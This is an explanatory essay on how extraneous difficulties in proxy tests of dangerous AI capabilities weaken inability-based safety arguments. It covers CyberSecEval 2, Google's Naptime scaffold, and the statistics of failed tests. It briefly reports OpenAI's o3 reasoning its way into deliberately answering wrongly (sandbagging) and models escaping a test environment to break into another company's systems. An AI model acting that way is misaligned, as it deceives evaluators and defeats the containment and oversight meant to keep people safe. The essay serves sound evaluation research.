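# Extraneous difficulty in proxy tests of dangerous AI capabilities

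## What is a proxy task, and which of its difficulties are extraneous?

A proxy task is a safe, testable task that stands in for a harmful one. AI developers and government institutes use proxy tasks to find out whether a model could, say, break into a power company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. The threat task is the harmful activity, whether an AI system would carry it out alone or help a person do it. The target skill is the ability that the proxy task measures and the threat task requires. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), an exercise in which the contestant must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable computer system.

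Passing a proxy test is fairly direct evidence that a model has the skill. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may have been held back by something absent from the real activity, such as an answer format used only in exams, an unfamiliar tool, or a time limit of a few minutes. An extraneous difficulty, or hurdle for short, is a demand of the proxy that someone carrying out the threat task would not have to meet.

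Testers usually cannot test the threat task itself. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) notes that it would be dangerous to find out directly whether a model can develop a bioweapon. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, adds cases in which a realistic test would be unethical, such as generating non-consensual intimate images. It also notes that testers may lack the time, infrastructure or niche expertise of the attacker they want to imitate.

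Containment is also a concern. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses the incident and concludes that safe tests cannot and should not be perfect copies of classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. So every test of a dangerous capability differs from reality in some way, and it matters a great deal for a safety argument whether the differences make the test easier or harder than the real task.

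### From a failed test to a claim of safety

Developers who call a model safe because it did badly on such tests are making what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. It is one of four building blocks in their framework for safety cases, which are structured rationales that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. They illustrate the blocks with a robber who might steal a diamond. In a control argument the robber is in jail. In an inability argument the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the jail makes no difference. The claim has to hold with every safeguard gone, even if the developer published the model for anyone to run. The argument goes like this:

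1. A red team, a group that takes the attacker's part, lists strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained the system.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them would also be unable to carry out those strategies.
3. Evaluators elicit the system's best performance, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out the most it can do. Clymer and colleagues took fine-tuning, that is, extra training on human demonstrations of the task, as the gold standard.
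4. The system fails the proxy tasks anyway.
5. The developer concludes that the system cannot carry out the strategies and therefore cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion also depends on other premises. Fine-tuning has to bring out any ability the system has. The system has to stay incapable during deployment, even if it learns or others modify it. And the red team has to be about as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies, although Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably miss some.

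Few developers write out this whole argument, but *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that people make it implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. It adds that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the level at which a system would count as dangerous.

A proxy's usefulness depends on how the red team designs it. Clymer and colleagues give some examples that pair a strategy with a proxy task. For the strategy of asking a chatbot for detailed bioweapon instructions, the proxy is to score above 50% on a set of questions related to bioweapon development. For the strategy of surviving and replicating on the internet while earning money, the proxy is to use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs.

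Failing a proxy shows that a system cannot do the threat task only if every system that could do the threat task could also do the proxy. This condition is demanding. In the Mechanical Turk pair, an AI system that gets stuck on the sign-up page might still earn money some other way, so its failure rules out only one route. The condition fails if the red team overlooks a route to the harm that doesn't require the skill under test. It also fails if the proxy contains a hurdle unrelated to that skill, because a system can have the skill and still fail the proxy. The condition is easier to defend for human misuse, where evaluators can study how attackers work, than for a system acting alone, which may find routes that no person would take.

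*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers assessed separately whether the tests captured the relevant abilities, whether the model really did poorly on them, and how far the poor results carried over to deployment. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the abilities on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in the form that matters in deployment. One of their complaints was that nobody had specified what tools and accumulated context the system might have in deployment.

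### A realistic test and an easier test

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the inability argument to cyberattacks. They start from a risk model, which names an actor, a means of harm and a target. In their example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. From this they derive two suites of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them, with thresholds that reflect how well more skilled people do. Evaluators then run the system on both suites. The final group of claims covers whether the evaluators ran the tests properly and tried hard enough.

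Goemans and colleagues count the proxies as adequate if failure on either suite implies that the risk model is of no concern, which is the necessity condition again. They conclude that the tasks "should accurately reflect real-world conditions", but this does not follow. Realism mainly helps with interpreting a pass, because a model that breaks into a faithful copy of a hospital network could probably break into the real one. Interpreting a failure depends on knowing whether the test required more than the real attack would.

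A test can be realistic in most respects and still be harder than the real task. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), which calls for evaluations to be as realistic as possible, gives the example of cyber tests that run without internet access for safety reasons, although real attackers typically have it. Even if the simulated network is accurate in every detail, a model that needs to look up the manual for an obscure server will fail.

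Conversely, an unrealistic test can support the inability argument fairly well. Suppose evaluators give the model a forty-line program, point out the faulty function and allow unlimited attempts. No attacker works under these conditions, but a model that still cannot exploit the fault is unlikely to exploit one in a large program where nobody has marked it. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar proxy, in which the system looks for authentication flaws and the evaluators supply a list of relevant information.

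Measures of similarity do not settle the matter either. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes placing tasks in a common space, computing the distance between a proxy and the threat task, and requiring good predictions at a given distance, for instance an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 (the proxy then accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks it was not fitted to). This would be better than guesswork, but distance does not show whether the proxy is harder or easier than the threat task. A slightly harder proxy and a slightly easier one can be equally close to it, and a failure means something quite different in each case.

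The inability argument needs a proxy that is strictly easier than the threat task. For each demand $i$ that either task makes, let $t_i$ be the level the threat task requires and $p_i$ the level the proxy requires. The proxy is strictly easier if $p_i \le t_i$ for every demand and $p_i < t_i$ for at least one. If only the proxy makes a demand, $t_i$ is zero, so one such demand is enough to keep the proxy from being strictly easier, even if the rest of the test is easy.

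Suppose a translator's job is to translate a dense patent into English in a week, using dictionaries. An agency tests her by giving her five minutes to translate a simple newspaper paragraph without a dictionary. The paragraph is easier than the patent, but the conditions are harder than any she would work under, so neither task is easier overall. She could fail the test and still be able to translate the patent.

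Knowing that most translators pass the test while only a few can manage the patent would not help the agency. The test would be easier by average pass rate, but a slow, thorough translator could still fail it and do the patent well. The same caution applies to what Clymer and colleagues call a margin of safety. They suggest testing easier versions of a dangerous task, so that a developer can show how far the hardest version a system manages is from the real task. That works if each version is strictly easier than the one above it. If the versions also differ in their hurdles, the distance between them has no clear meaning. How much a hurdle weakens the evidence then depends on how often capable systems fail because of it.

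### Deciding which demands are extraneous

A demand of a proxy task is extraneous if the person or system pursuing the threat would not have to meet it, or could get rid of it without giving up more than they are willing to.

The part about cost is needed because attackers face many obstacles that they can easily remove. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, hold agents back on tests of web navigation. (An agent is a model that acts in several steps, using tools and seeing their results.) An AI system working alone has to deal with CAPTCHAs on the real internet too, but a fraudster working with the system can solve one in a few seconds. If the threat involves such a fraudster, the CAPTCHA is an extraneous difficulty, even though it is realistic.

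Five kinds of extraneous demand come up repeatedly. The most visible is a contrived format. Some cybersecurity questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, require the model to predict what a procedure would output, whereas an attacker would just run the code. Gekker and colleagues object to these questions and to challenges from a student hacking competition that have little to do with security, including one that requires finding a path through a maze stored inside a machine-learning model.

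Unfamiliar tools are an extraneous difficulty when the test forces an agent to use software that nobody planning an attack would choose. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmarks in which tool-use errors account for more than half of all failed tasks. Some of those errors would also occur in an attack, since attackers' tools malfunction too, but errors caused by command syntax peculiar to the test would not.

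A test can also add extraneous difficulty by leaving out context. Someone with a target in mind would describe it to the model, paste in the manuals and keep notes between sessions, but a test that starts from a bare prompt in a sealed environment includes none of this.

Whether a ban on retries or feedback is extraneous depends on the stage of the attack. Someone developing an attack against their own copy of a program can read the error messages and retry as often as they like, so the ban is extraneous at that stage. During an attack on a live network monitored by a security team, one clumsy attempt may raise the alarm, so a strict limit on attempts reflects a real difficulty.

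Short limits on time or length need the same care. Gekker and colleagues class time limits and caps on attempts as constraints outside the subject matter, which can be used either to adjust a task's difficulty without changing its focus or to simulate constraints that real attackers face. If a model's failure on a test is to count as evidence of safety, only the second use is legitimate. A limit that the designer added to make the task harder is an extraneous difficulty. Red herrings, which are on the same list, are also extraneous unless the software that attackers target really contains them. One example is misleading variable names that refer to unrelated cryptographic standards.

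### The answer depends on the actor

Psychologists dealt with this problem long before anyone tested language models. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls it construct-irrelevant difficulty, where the "construct" is the ability a test is meant to measure. His example is a test of subject knowledge that requires too much reading, so poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. Developmental psychologists, who have long argued over whether small children lack an ability or merely fail the task, use the term "task demands". Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied that term to AI and found in experiments that such demands lowered the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. They also distinguish reducing task demands, which makes a test purer, from making the test easier.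 Smaller numbers make an arithmetic test easier, whereas taking the sums out of their word problems changes the task demands and leaves the arithmetic as hard as it was.

Messick points out that if a test is meant to predict performance in a job that involves heavy reading, the reading in the test is relevant after all. He calls deciding what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue", because it depends on what the score is for. The same is true of tests of AI.

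Whether a difficulty is extraneous depends largely on who the attacker is. CSIS pictures each actor on a partly built ladder of expertise, money, equipment, access and staff, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. A hurdle can be real for an actor with few of these resources and trivial for one with more. A beginner who types questions into a chatbot may not know how to connect the model to better tools, so awkward tools are part of the threat task for the beginner. A criminal group with two programmers would fix the problem in an afternoon. Gekker and colleagues use the example of software developers who attack the infrastructure company they work for. These insiders already know the network, so a test that requires the model to discover the network's layout first would add work that the insiders have already done.

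This is a problem for a shortcut in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, the ones that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system unable to enable those is unlikely to be a high concern elsewhere. But the system may fail to help a non-expert because the non-expert cannot set up the tools it needs. A skilled attacker does not have that problem, so the failure is little evidence of what the system could do in more capable hands. Goemans and colleagues partly recognize this, since they call for separate automated tests on the ground that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the model.

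Whether a difficulty is extraneous depends on the scope of the claim as well as the actor. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a cap on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A tight cap that cuts the agent off midway distorts a benchmark meant to measure the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks. But if the benchmark is meant only to describe one model with one set of supporting software on one budget, the cap is part of what it describes. An inability argument makes a general claim about what a system can do in any realistic setting, so a cap can rarely be excused this way in such an argument.

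### Other reasons why a capable model fails

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. Extraneous difficulty, a fault of the task, is one reason performance can fall short of competence. Weak elicitation is a fault of the evaluator's effort, such as a careless prompt, no fine-tuning, or no search for a better approach after a bad first attempt. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, comes from the model itself. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer incorrectly on purpose.

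Goemans and colleagues divide underelicitation into "prosaic" underelicitation (insufficient rigour by the evaluators) and sandbagging, and assume without evidence that these are its only key sources. A hurdle belongs to neither. The translator with five minutes and no dictionary, for example, was not holding back, and a better-worded instruction would not have helped her. In their template, a hurdle would come under the adequacy of the proxy tasks, a separate claim supported mostly by expert judgement and baseline experiments with people. An evaluator can therefore do everything right on elicitation, with a model that is trying its best, and still record a failure that is very weak evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

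Hurdles and weak elicitation overlap, mainly in answer formats and scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and turns it into an agent. A clumsy scaffold is a fault of the task if the test prescribes it and a fault of the evaluators' effort if they chose it freely, though the log of the failed run may look identical in both cases. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators who aim for the highest standard of elicitation to keep revising prompts, scaffolds and training until they see no more spurious failures, meaning failures that have an easy fix and do not reflect a missing ability. These revisions also remove some hurdles, since a few dozen training examples may be enough to teach a model an odd answer format. But only a change to the test can remove hurdles such as a blocked internet connection or a five-minute limit.

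## How much does an extra hurdle weaken the evidence from a failure?

To pass a proxy task, a model has to use the target skill successfully and also clear any hurdle that the test adds. Let $s$ be the chance that the model uses the skill successfully on a given attempt, and $h$ the chance that it then clears the hurdle. The pass rate on the test is

$$p = s \times h.$$

Suppose a model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw on 50% of its attempts but gives its answer in the required format only 20% of the time. It will pass the test 10% of the time, but an attacker who uses it and doesn't care about the format will succeed 50% of the time.

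The formula is exact if $h$ is the chance of clearing the hurdle on attempts where the skill has worked. Evaluators rarely know that figure. They are more likely to know how often the model gets the format right in general, and using that number in the formula assumes that using the skill and clearing the hurdle are independent. With both chances at 50%, independence gives a pass rate of 25%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. If both depend on the model reading the instructions carefully, they will tend to succeed together, and the true pass rate will be higher than the formula predicts. If a hard exploit uses up the tokens that the model needs for formatting its answer, the true pass rate will be lower. This case is the more worrying one for safety, because evaluators will overestimate $h$ and treat a failure as stronger evidence than it is.

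### Twenty failures in a row

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a proxy task. Its pass rate need not be zero, since a model that passes occasionally could have had bad luck. The usual way to bound the rate is to find the value of $p$ at which 20 straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.14.$$

This is the 95% upper bound. The rule of three quickly approximates it by dividing three by the number of attempts, which gives 15% here. Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methodological guide, recommends the rule but also tells researchers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. In a capability test, $h$ measures that thoroughness.

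Without a hurdle, $h$ is 1 and the 14% is also a bound on $s$. With $h = 0.2$, the bound on $s$ is 14% divided by 0.2, or about 70%, so the model might well succeed on most of its attempts at the real task. If $h$ is below 0.14, the bound goes over 100% and the 20 failures rule out nothing, because even a model that used the skill correctly every time could plausibly have produced them.

| Chance of clearing the hurdle ($h$) | Bound on $s$ after 20 failures | After 100 failures | After 500 failures |
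|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hurdle) | 14% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.1 | no bound | 30% | 6% |

More attempts can make up for this kind of hurdle. With $h = 0.2$, evaluators need about 107 failures to reach the bound that 20 failures would give on a test without the hurdle.

### Hurdles that block every attempt

The table assumes that the model has a separate chance of clearing the hurdle on each attempt, as it does when it sometimes forgets a formatting rule. Other hurdles stay the same from one attempt to the next. If the test environment lacks a tool that the task requires, or the grading software rejects correct answers, even a skilled model will fail every attempt, whether it makes 20 or 2,000, and its results will look the same as those of a model with no skill.

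Shared causes of this kind can badly distort calculations that treat attempts as independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of what evaluators may conclude when an agent fails every run of a test, gives an example. One hidden factor, fixed for a whole series of attempts, determines whether they all succeed or all fail. If the factor is favourable 10% of the time, someone who tests two steps of a task separately will find a 10% success rate on each and conclude that the agent completes both 1% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

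Evaluators can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a fixed hurdle weakens the evidence from a failure. The rule updates a belief by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. In an invented example, evaluators start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is capable of some attack. A capable model passes the test with probability 0.9 if nothing hinders it, and an incapable model never passes. In 200 such cases without a hurdle, 90 of the 100 capable models would pass and 10 would fail, as would all 100 incapable models. Capable models would therefore account for 10 of the 110 failures, so a failure lowers the evaluators' estimate from 50% to about 9%.

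Now suppose there is a 70% chance that the test has a fatal hurdle, one that stops any model on every attempt. Only 30 of the 100 capable models get a fair test, and 27 of those pass. The other 73 capable models fail. They now account for 73 of 173 failures, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is capable only from 50% to about 42%.

Repeating the test hardly helps. After 20 attempts, nearly all the capable models given a fair test will have passed, but the 70 that ran into the fatal hurdle will still have failed, so the probability that a model is capable despite failing falls only from 42% to 41%. A failure should also make the evaluators more suspicious of the test. In this example, a single failure raises the probability of a fatal hurdle from 70% to 81%, because a test with a fatal hurdle always produces a failure, while a sound test does so only some of the time.

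Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied similar reasoning to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the risk from particle accelerators. They pointed out that an estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let $a$ be the chance that the argument is sound, $c$ the chance of catastrophe if it is, and $d$ the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

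$$a\,c + (1-a)\,d.$$

In their example, a report's argument gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The formula also gives the 42% above. Here $a$ is the chance that the test was free of a fatal hurdle, which is 19% after the failure. The chance that the model is capable is $c$ = 9% if the test was free of one and $d$ = 50%, the evaluators' starting estimate, if it wasn't.

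Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument leaves less room for error. For capability tests, this means a different test is worth more than another run of the same one. With the numbers above, failures on five different tests, each with its own 30% chance of being sound, would lower the probability that the model is capable to about 17%. It would take eight such tests to do better than a single test known to be clean. These figures hold only if the tests' faults are independent, and they may not be if all the tests run on the same scaffold.

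The fullest published treatment of failed tests is by Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, who writes mainly about attempts to get harmful outputs from models. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a test brings out the harmful behaviour in a model with elevated risk, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so in an acceptable model. After $n$ independent trials without a success, evaluators should multiply their odds that the model is dangerous by

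$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

In the example with the fatal hurdle, $q_1$ is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and $q_0$ is zero, so one failure multiplies the odds by 0.73. Evaluators can get the exponent wrong by counting trials that aren't independent. Kaur insists that a trial counts as independent only if the testers start over with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Repeated runs in the same faulty environment don't meet that condition.

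Kaur also calculates how small the multiplier should be before a developer relies on it. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, needs a multiplier of 0.01 or less. But however many times the model fails a single test, the multiplier can't fall below the probability that the test has a fatal hurdle. Unless this regulator is at least 99% sure that the test has no fatal hurdle, no number of failures on it will be enough.

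### Hurdles at every step

An agent may meet the same hurdle many times within one attempt. Suppose a test requires an unusual command format at every step, and the agent gets it right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting through ten steps is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and its chance of getting through 50 is about 8%. An error rate that matters little on a short test can therefore make success on a long one very unlikely.

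These figures assume that slips are independent and that a single slip ends the attempt. If the agent could notice a slip and retry once at each step, it would complete all ten steps about 98% of the time. Slips may also cluster. If the agent misreads the format at the start of 5% of its runs and gets every command wrong in those, it will still complete the other 95%.

Compounding also affects the milestone method, a common way to estimate small success rates that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024. Evaluators divide a long task into stages, start the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics, with 100 complete runs of each task and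 100 samples per milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent gave every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on just one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low because the agents had found routes that the milestones did not allow for. An attacker usually cares only about the outcome, so requiring a fixed route is an extraneous demand. It led to underestimates here even though the researchers had picked tasks whose steps mostly had to come in order.

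A hurdle at every milestone would weaken the evidence more. In the original DeepMind study, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all 40 runs of a four-milestone task, ten at each milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated that such a record gives 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 166 tries, provided the results carry over to real use and each new try starts from the beginning.

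If each milestone had contained a hurdle that a capable agent clears half the time (an invented figure, for illustration), the bound on the agent's real ability at each milestone would double. The bound on completing all four would grow by a factor of $2^4$, or 16, and the same 40 failures would cover only 10 tries. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume there are no such hurdles as part of their "transport assumption", which is that success rates in the test are at least as high as those in deployment. They stress that the test itself does not check this assumption.

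Doubts about the premises of a safety argument also compound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part has seven components, and developers would need 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the whole. If one component were a claim that the proxy tasks contain no fatal hurdle, and evaluators were only 30% sure of it, confidence in the argument could not exceed 30%. The conclusion might still be true, but the failed tests would do little to support it. The paper's checklist of possible flaws includes a developer choosing a particularly difficult proxy task, which it attributes to confirmation bias, and the proposed fix is to switch to an easier task.

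### When nobody knows the size of the hurdle

If evaluators know $h$, they can divide the bound by it or run more attempts. If they don't, they will probably ignore the hurdle, which amounts to assuming that $h$ is 1. If they know only that $h$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, then after 20 failures the upper bound on $s$ could be as low as 15%, or there could be no bound at all.

When $h$ is uncertain, using its average value can overstate the evidence from repeated failures. Suppose a capable model uses the skill successfully on 90% of attempts, and evaluators again start at 50% that the model is capable. If they know that $h$ is 0.55, 20 failures leave about a one in 860,000 chance that the model is capable. If $h$ is instead equally likely to be 1 or 0.1 for the whole test, its average is still 0.55, but 20 failures leave about a 7% chance. A capable model would almost never fail 20 times with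 $h$ at 1, but would do so about 15% of the time with $h$ at 0.1. A long run of failures is therefore evidence of a high hurdle as well as a missing skill, and using the average ignores the first possibility.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the same uncertainty mathematically. It places dangers on a single scale of severity and assigns the tests a sensitivity at each level. The highest level of danger that the tests detect is a lower bound on what the system can do. If the sensitivity is a constant $k$, this bound eventually falls short of the system's true level by an average of $1/k$. A hurdle that a capable model clears one time in five would cut the sensitivity to a fifth and make the average shortfall five times as large. If the tests originally had a 5% chance of missing a system past some danger threshold, that chance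 would rise to about 55%.

Bova and colleagues did not put real numbers into their model. They considered evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and concluded that it is hard to infer the sensitivity of real tests from published results. Kaur writes that evaluators would need a positive control, meaning a model already known to have the capability, on which they could measure how often the test detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate, and "without it a null result cannot be weighed at all". That is a little too strong, because an evaluator with a rough idea of $q_1$ can still give a range, as in the example of the 20 failures, although the range may be too wide to be useful. Even a measured rate may be too high if the model under test behaves differently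 from the control, for instance because it underperforms on purpose.

### Why a pass is still informative

A hurdle makes passes rarer but does little to weaken the evidence from a pass. Since $h$ can't be more than 1, the pass rate can't exceed $s$. A model that passes 15% of the time therefore has a real success rate of at least 15%, allowing for sampling error, whatever the value of $h$.

If the test has a 30% chance of being free of a fatal hurdle, a capable model that would pass a clean version 90% of the time passes this one 27% of the time. If an incapable model passes by a fluke 1% of the time, a pass is 27 times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one. By Bayes' rule, a pass then raises the evaluators' probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 96%, compared with about 99% on a clean test. The possible hurdle therefore lowers their probability after a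 pass by about three percentage points, but raises it after a failure by more than thirty.

However, a failure is sometimes stronger evidence than a success. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts with one that does so half as often. On a test of 520 prompts, finding no harmful answers is about 1.4 times as informative as finding exactly one, because the worse model would be expected to give about five. But this compares two rates of harm, and it assumes that the test detects harmful answers equally well throughout. When the question is whether a model can carry out an attack at all, a single reproducible pass is strong evidence that it can, unless the solution had leaked or the proxy left out the hard part of the real task.

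## What changes when a model may reason, use tools and test its answers?

In April 2024 researchers at Meta published a benchmark on which the leading language models did badly at exploiting software flaws. They concluded that the models were unlikely to have much effect on that field. Later that year two security researchers at Google raised one model's score on part of the benchmark from 0.05 to 1.00 by letting it reason, use tools and check its answers, without altering the model itself. Their published scores show roughly how much some of these changes mattered.

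### Meta's test

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, wanted to track AI's progress in exploiting software flaws because a breakthrough could matter for security and policy. They wrote software that generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a flaw and a known solution hidden from the model. Most of the programs were random and new, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

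In the buffer overflow tests, a program copies its input into a block of memory without checking that it fits, so an overlong input spills into neighbouring data. A model scored 0.5 for causing the spill and 1.0 for also leaving a required value there. The advanced memory corruption tests covered a wider range of errors, and a model scored 1 for triggering the error and 0 otherwise.

The model received the whole source file and had to reply in JSON, a format for structured data, with a single field containing its answer. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or see the effect of its answer. Bhatt and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4 did not support JSON output. They kept the test minimal because they wanted a benchmark that assumed nothing about the system around the model.

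GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on buffer overflow, and most of the models scored 0. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation". This inability argument assumes that a model able to exploit real software would have scored higher on the test.

### The same tasks in Naptime

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in software, thought that the tasks as Meta posed them were "unrealistically difficult". A human researcher forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises it, and Meta's format allowed none of that. Since mid-2023 their team had been building a system for this kind of work, which they called Naptime because it might let them nap while it did their jobs. It followed five principles:

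- The model has room to reason at length.
- It works in an interactive environment, where it can correct near misses.
- It has specialised tools like those of a human researcher.
- Software checks each solution automatically, so nobody has to judge whether it is right.
- It makes several independent attempts, because the models proved inefficient at exploring several hypotheses within one.

The model had a browser for looking up parts of the source code, a Python interpreter for exact calculations, a debugger for watching the program run, and a reporting tool for declaring success or giving up. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

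Glazunov and Brand first repeated Meta's original prompt with one, ten and 20 attempts per task, then did the same in Naptime. With several attempts, the score reflects the best one. These are the results for buffer overflow:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
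| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Retries alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20. All of that was partial credit, so the model earned 0.5 on about 40% of the tasks and solved none. To earn the 0.5, a model needs an input whose length falls within a four-byte range, and a model that varies its guesses will eventually hit that range by luck. Full marks also require the right value, which no attempt with the original prompt produced. Glazunov and Brand therefore expected these scores to level off at around 0.50 however often the model tried. The Gemini models varied their answers less and gained almost nothing from retries.

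Meta's test format made full solutions nearly impossible, even for a model with the relevant skill. Twenty straight failures on a task put the 95% upper bound on the pass rate at 14%, yet the same model averaged 0.71 on a single Naptime attempt. The bound was valid for Meta's version of the test but nearly useless as a bound on the skill.

Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.20 to 1.00, with 20 attempts allowed in both conditions. Reasoning, tools and feedback all contributed, but the table doesn't show how much each one did, because Glazunov and Brand did not test them separately. Written reasoning alone might account for much of the gain. The comparison is also a little uneven, because within one 16-step attempt the model can try an input, see it fail and try another. This hardly matters for a safety argument, since an attacker with a copy of the program can do all of these things.

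The advertised improvement of "up to 20x" compares Meta's score of 0.05 with Naptime's score after ten or more attempts. If both get 20 attempts, the improvement is fivefold.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing, scoring 0.19 with retries alone and 0.21 in Naptime. It may have lacked the skill, but it may also have struggled with Naptime itself, which requires a model to chain several tool calls, write valid Python, run the target program and report the result. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to do all of this reliably in one attempt. Hu and Frank's finding that extra demands hurt weaker models most would apply to a powerful toolkit too, so a small model's low score in Naptime is also ambiguous.

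### One missing sentence

Meta's prompt did not mention that solving the task meant exploiting a memory flaw, and Glazunov and Brand at first left this out too. When they read the logs, they saw that the omission was holding the smaller models back, so they added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to make the program output a score of 1.0. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

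GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored almost full marks without the sentence, so they evidently worked out the goal. An attacker would tell the model the goal, so leaving it out is a clear case of extraneous difficulty. The added sentence also reveals that a flaw exists, which an attacker looking at real software would not always know. This does no harm in a rule-out test, because if a model fails even with the hint, the failure is better evidence that it lacks the skill.

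### Memory corruption

On the memory corruption tests, some of the low scores came from how the test registered success. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors as they happen, so that a program would crash more consistently when a model triggered one. With the original prompt and a single attempt, this change raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32. Some of the increase may not have come from answers that Meta's version wrongly failed, because AddressSanitizer also catches errors that would not have crashed the program without it.

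The researchers also found that some of the generated programs had an unintended easy solution. A routine check made the program crash on certain unexpected characters, so a model could pass without reaching the planted flaw. The researchers removed the check and ran everything again.

| Model and version of the tests | Original prompt with detector, 1 attempt | Original prompt with detector, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
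|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, before the fix | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, after the fix | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, before the fix | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, after the fix | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

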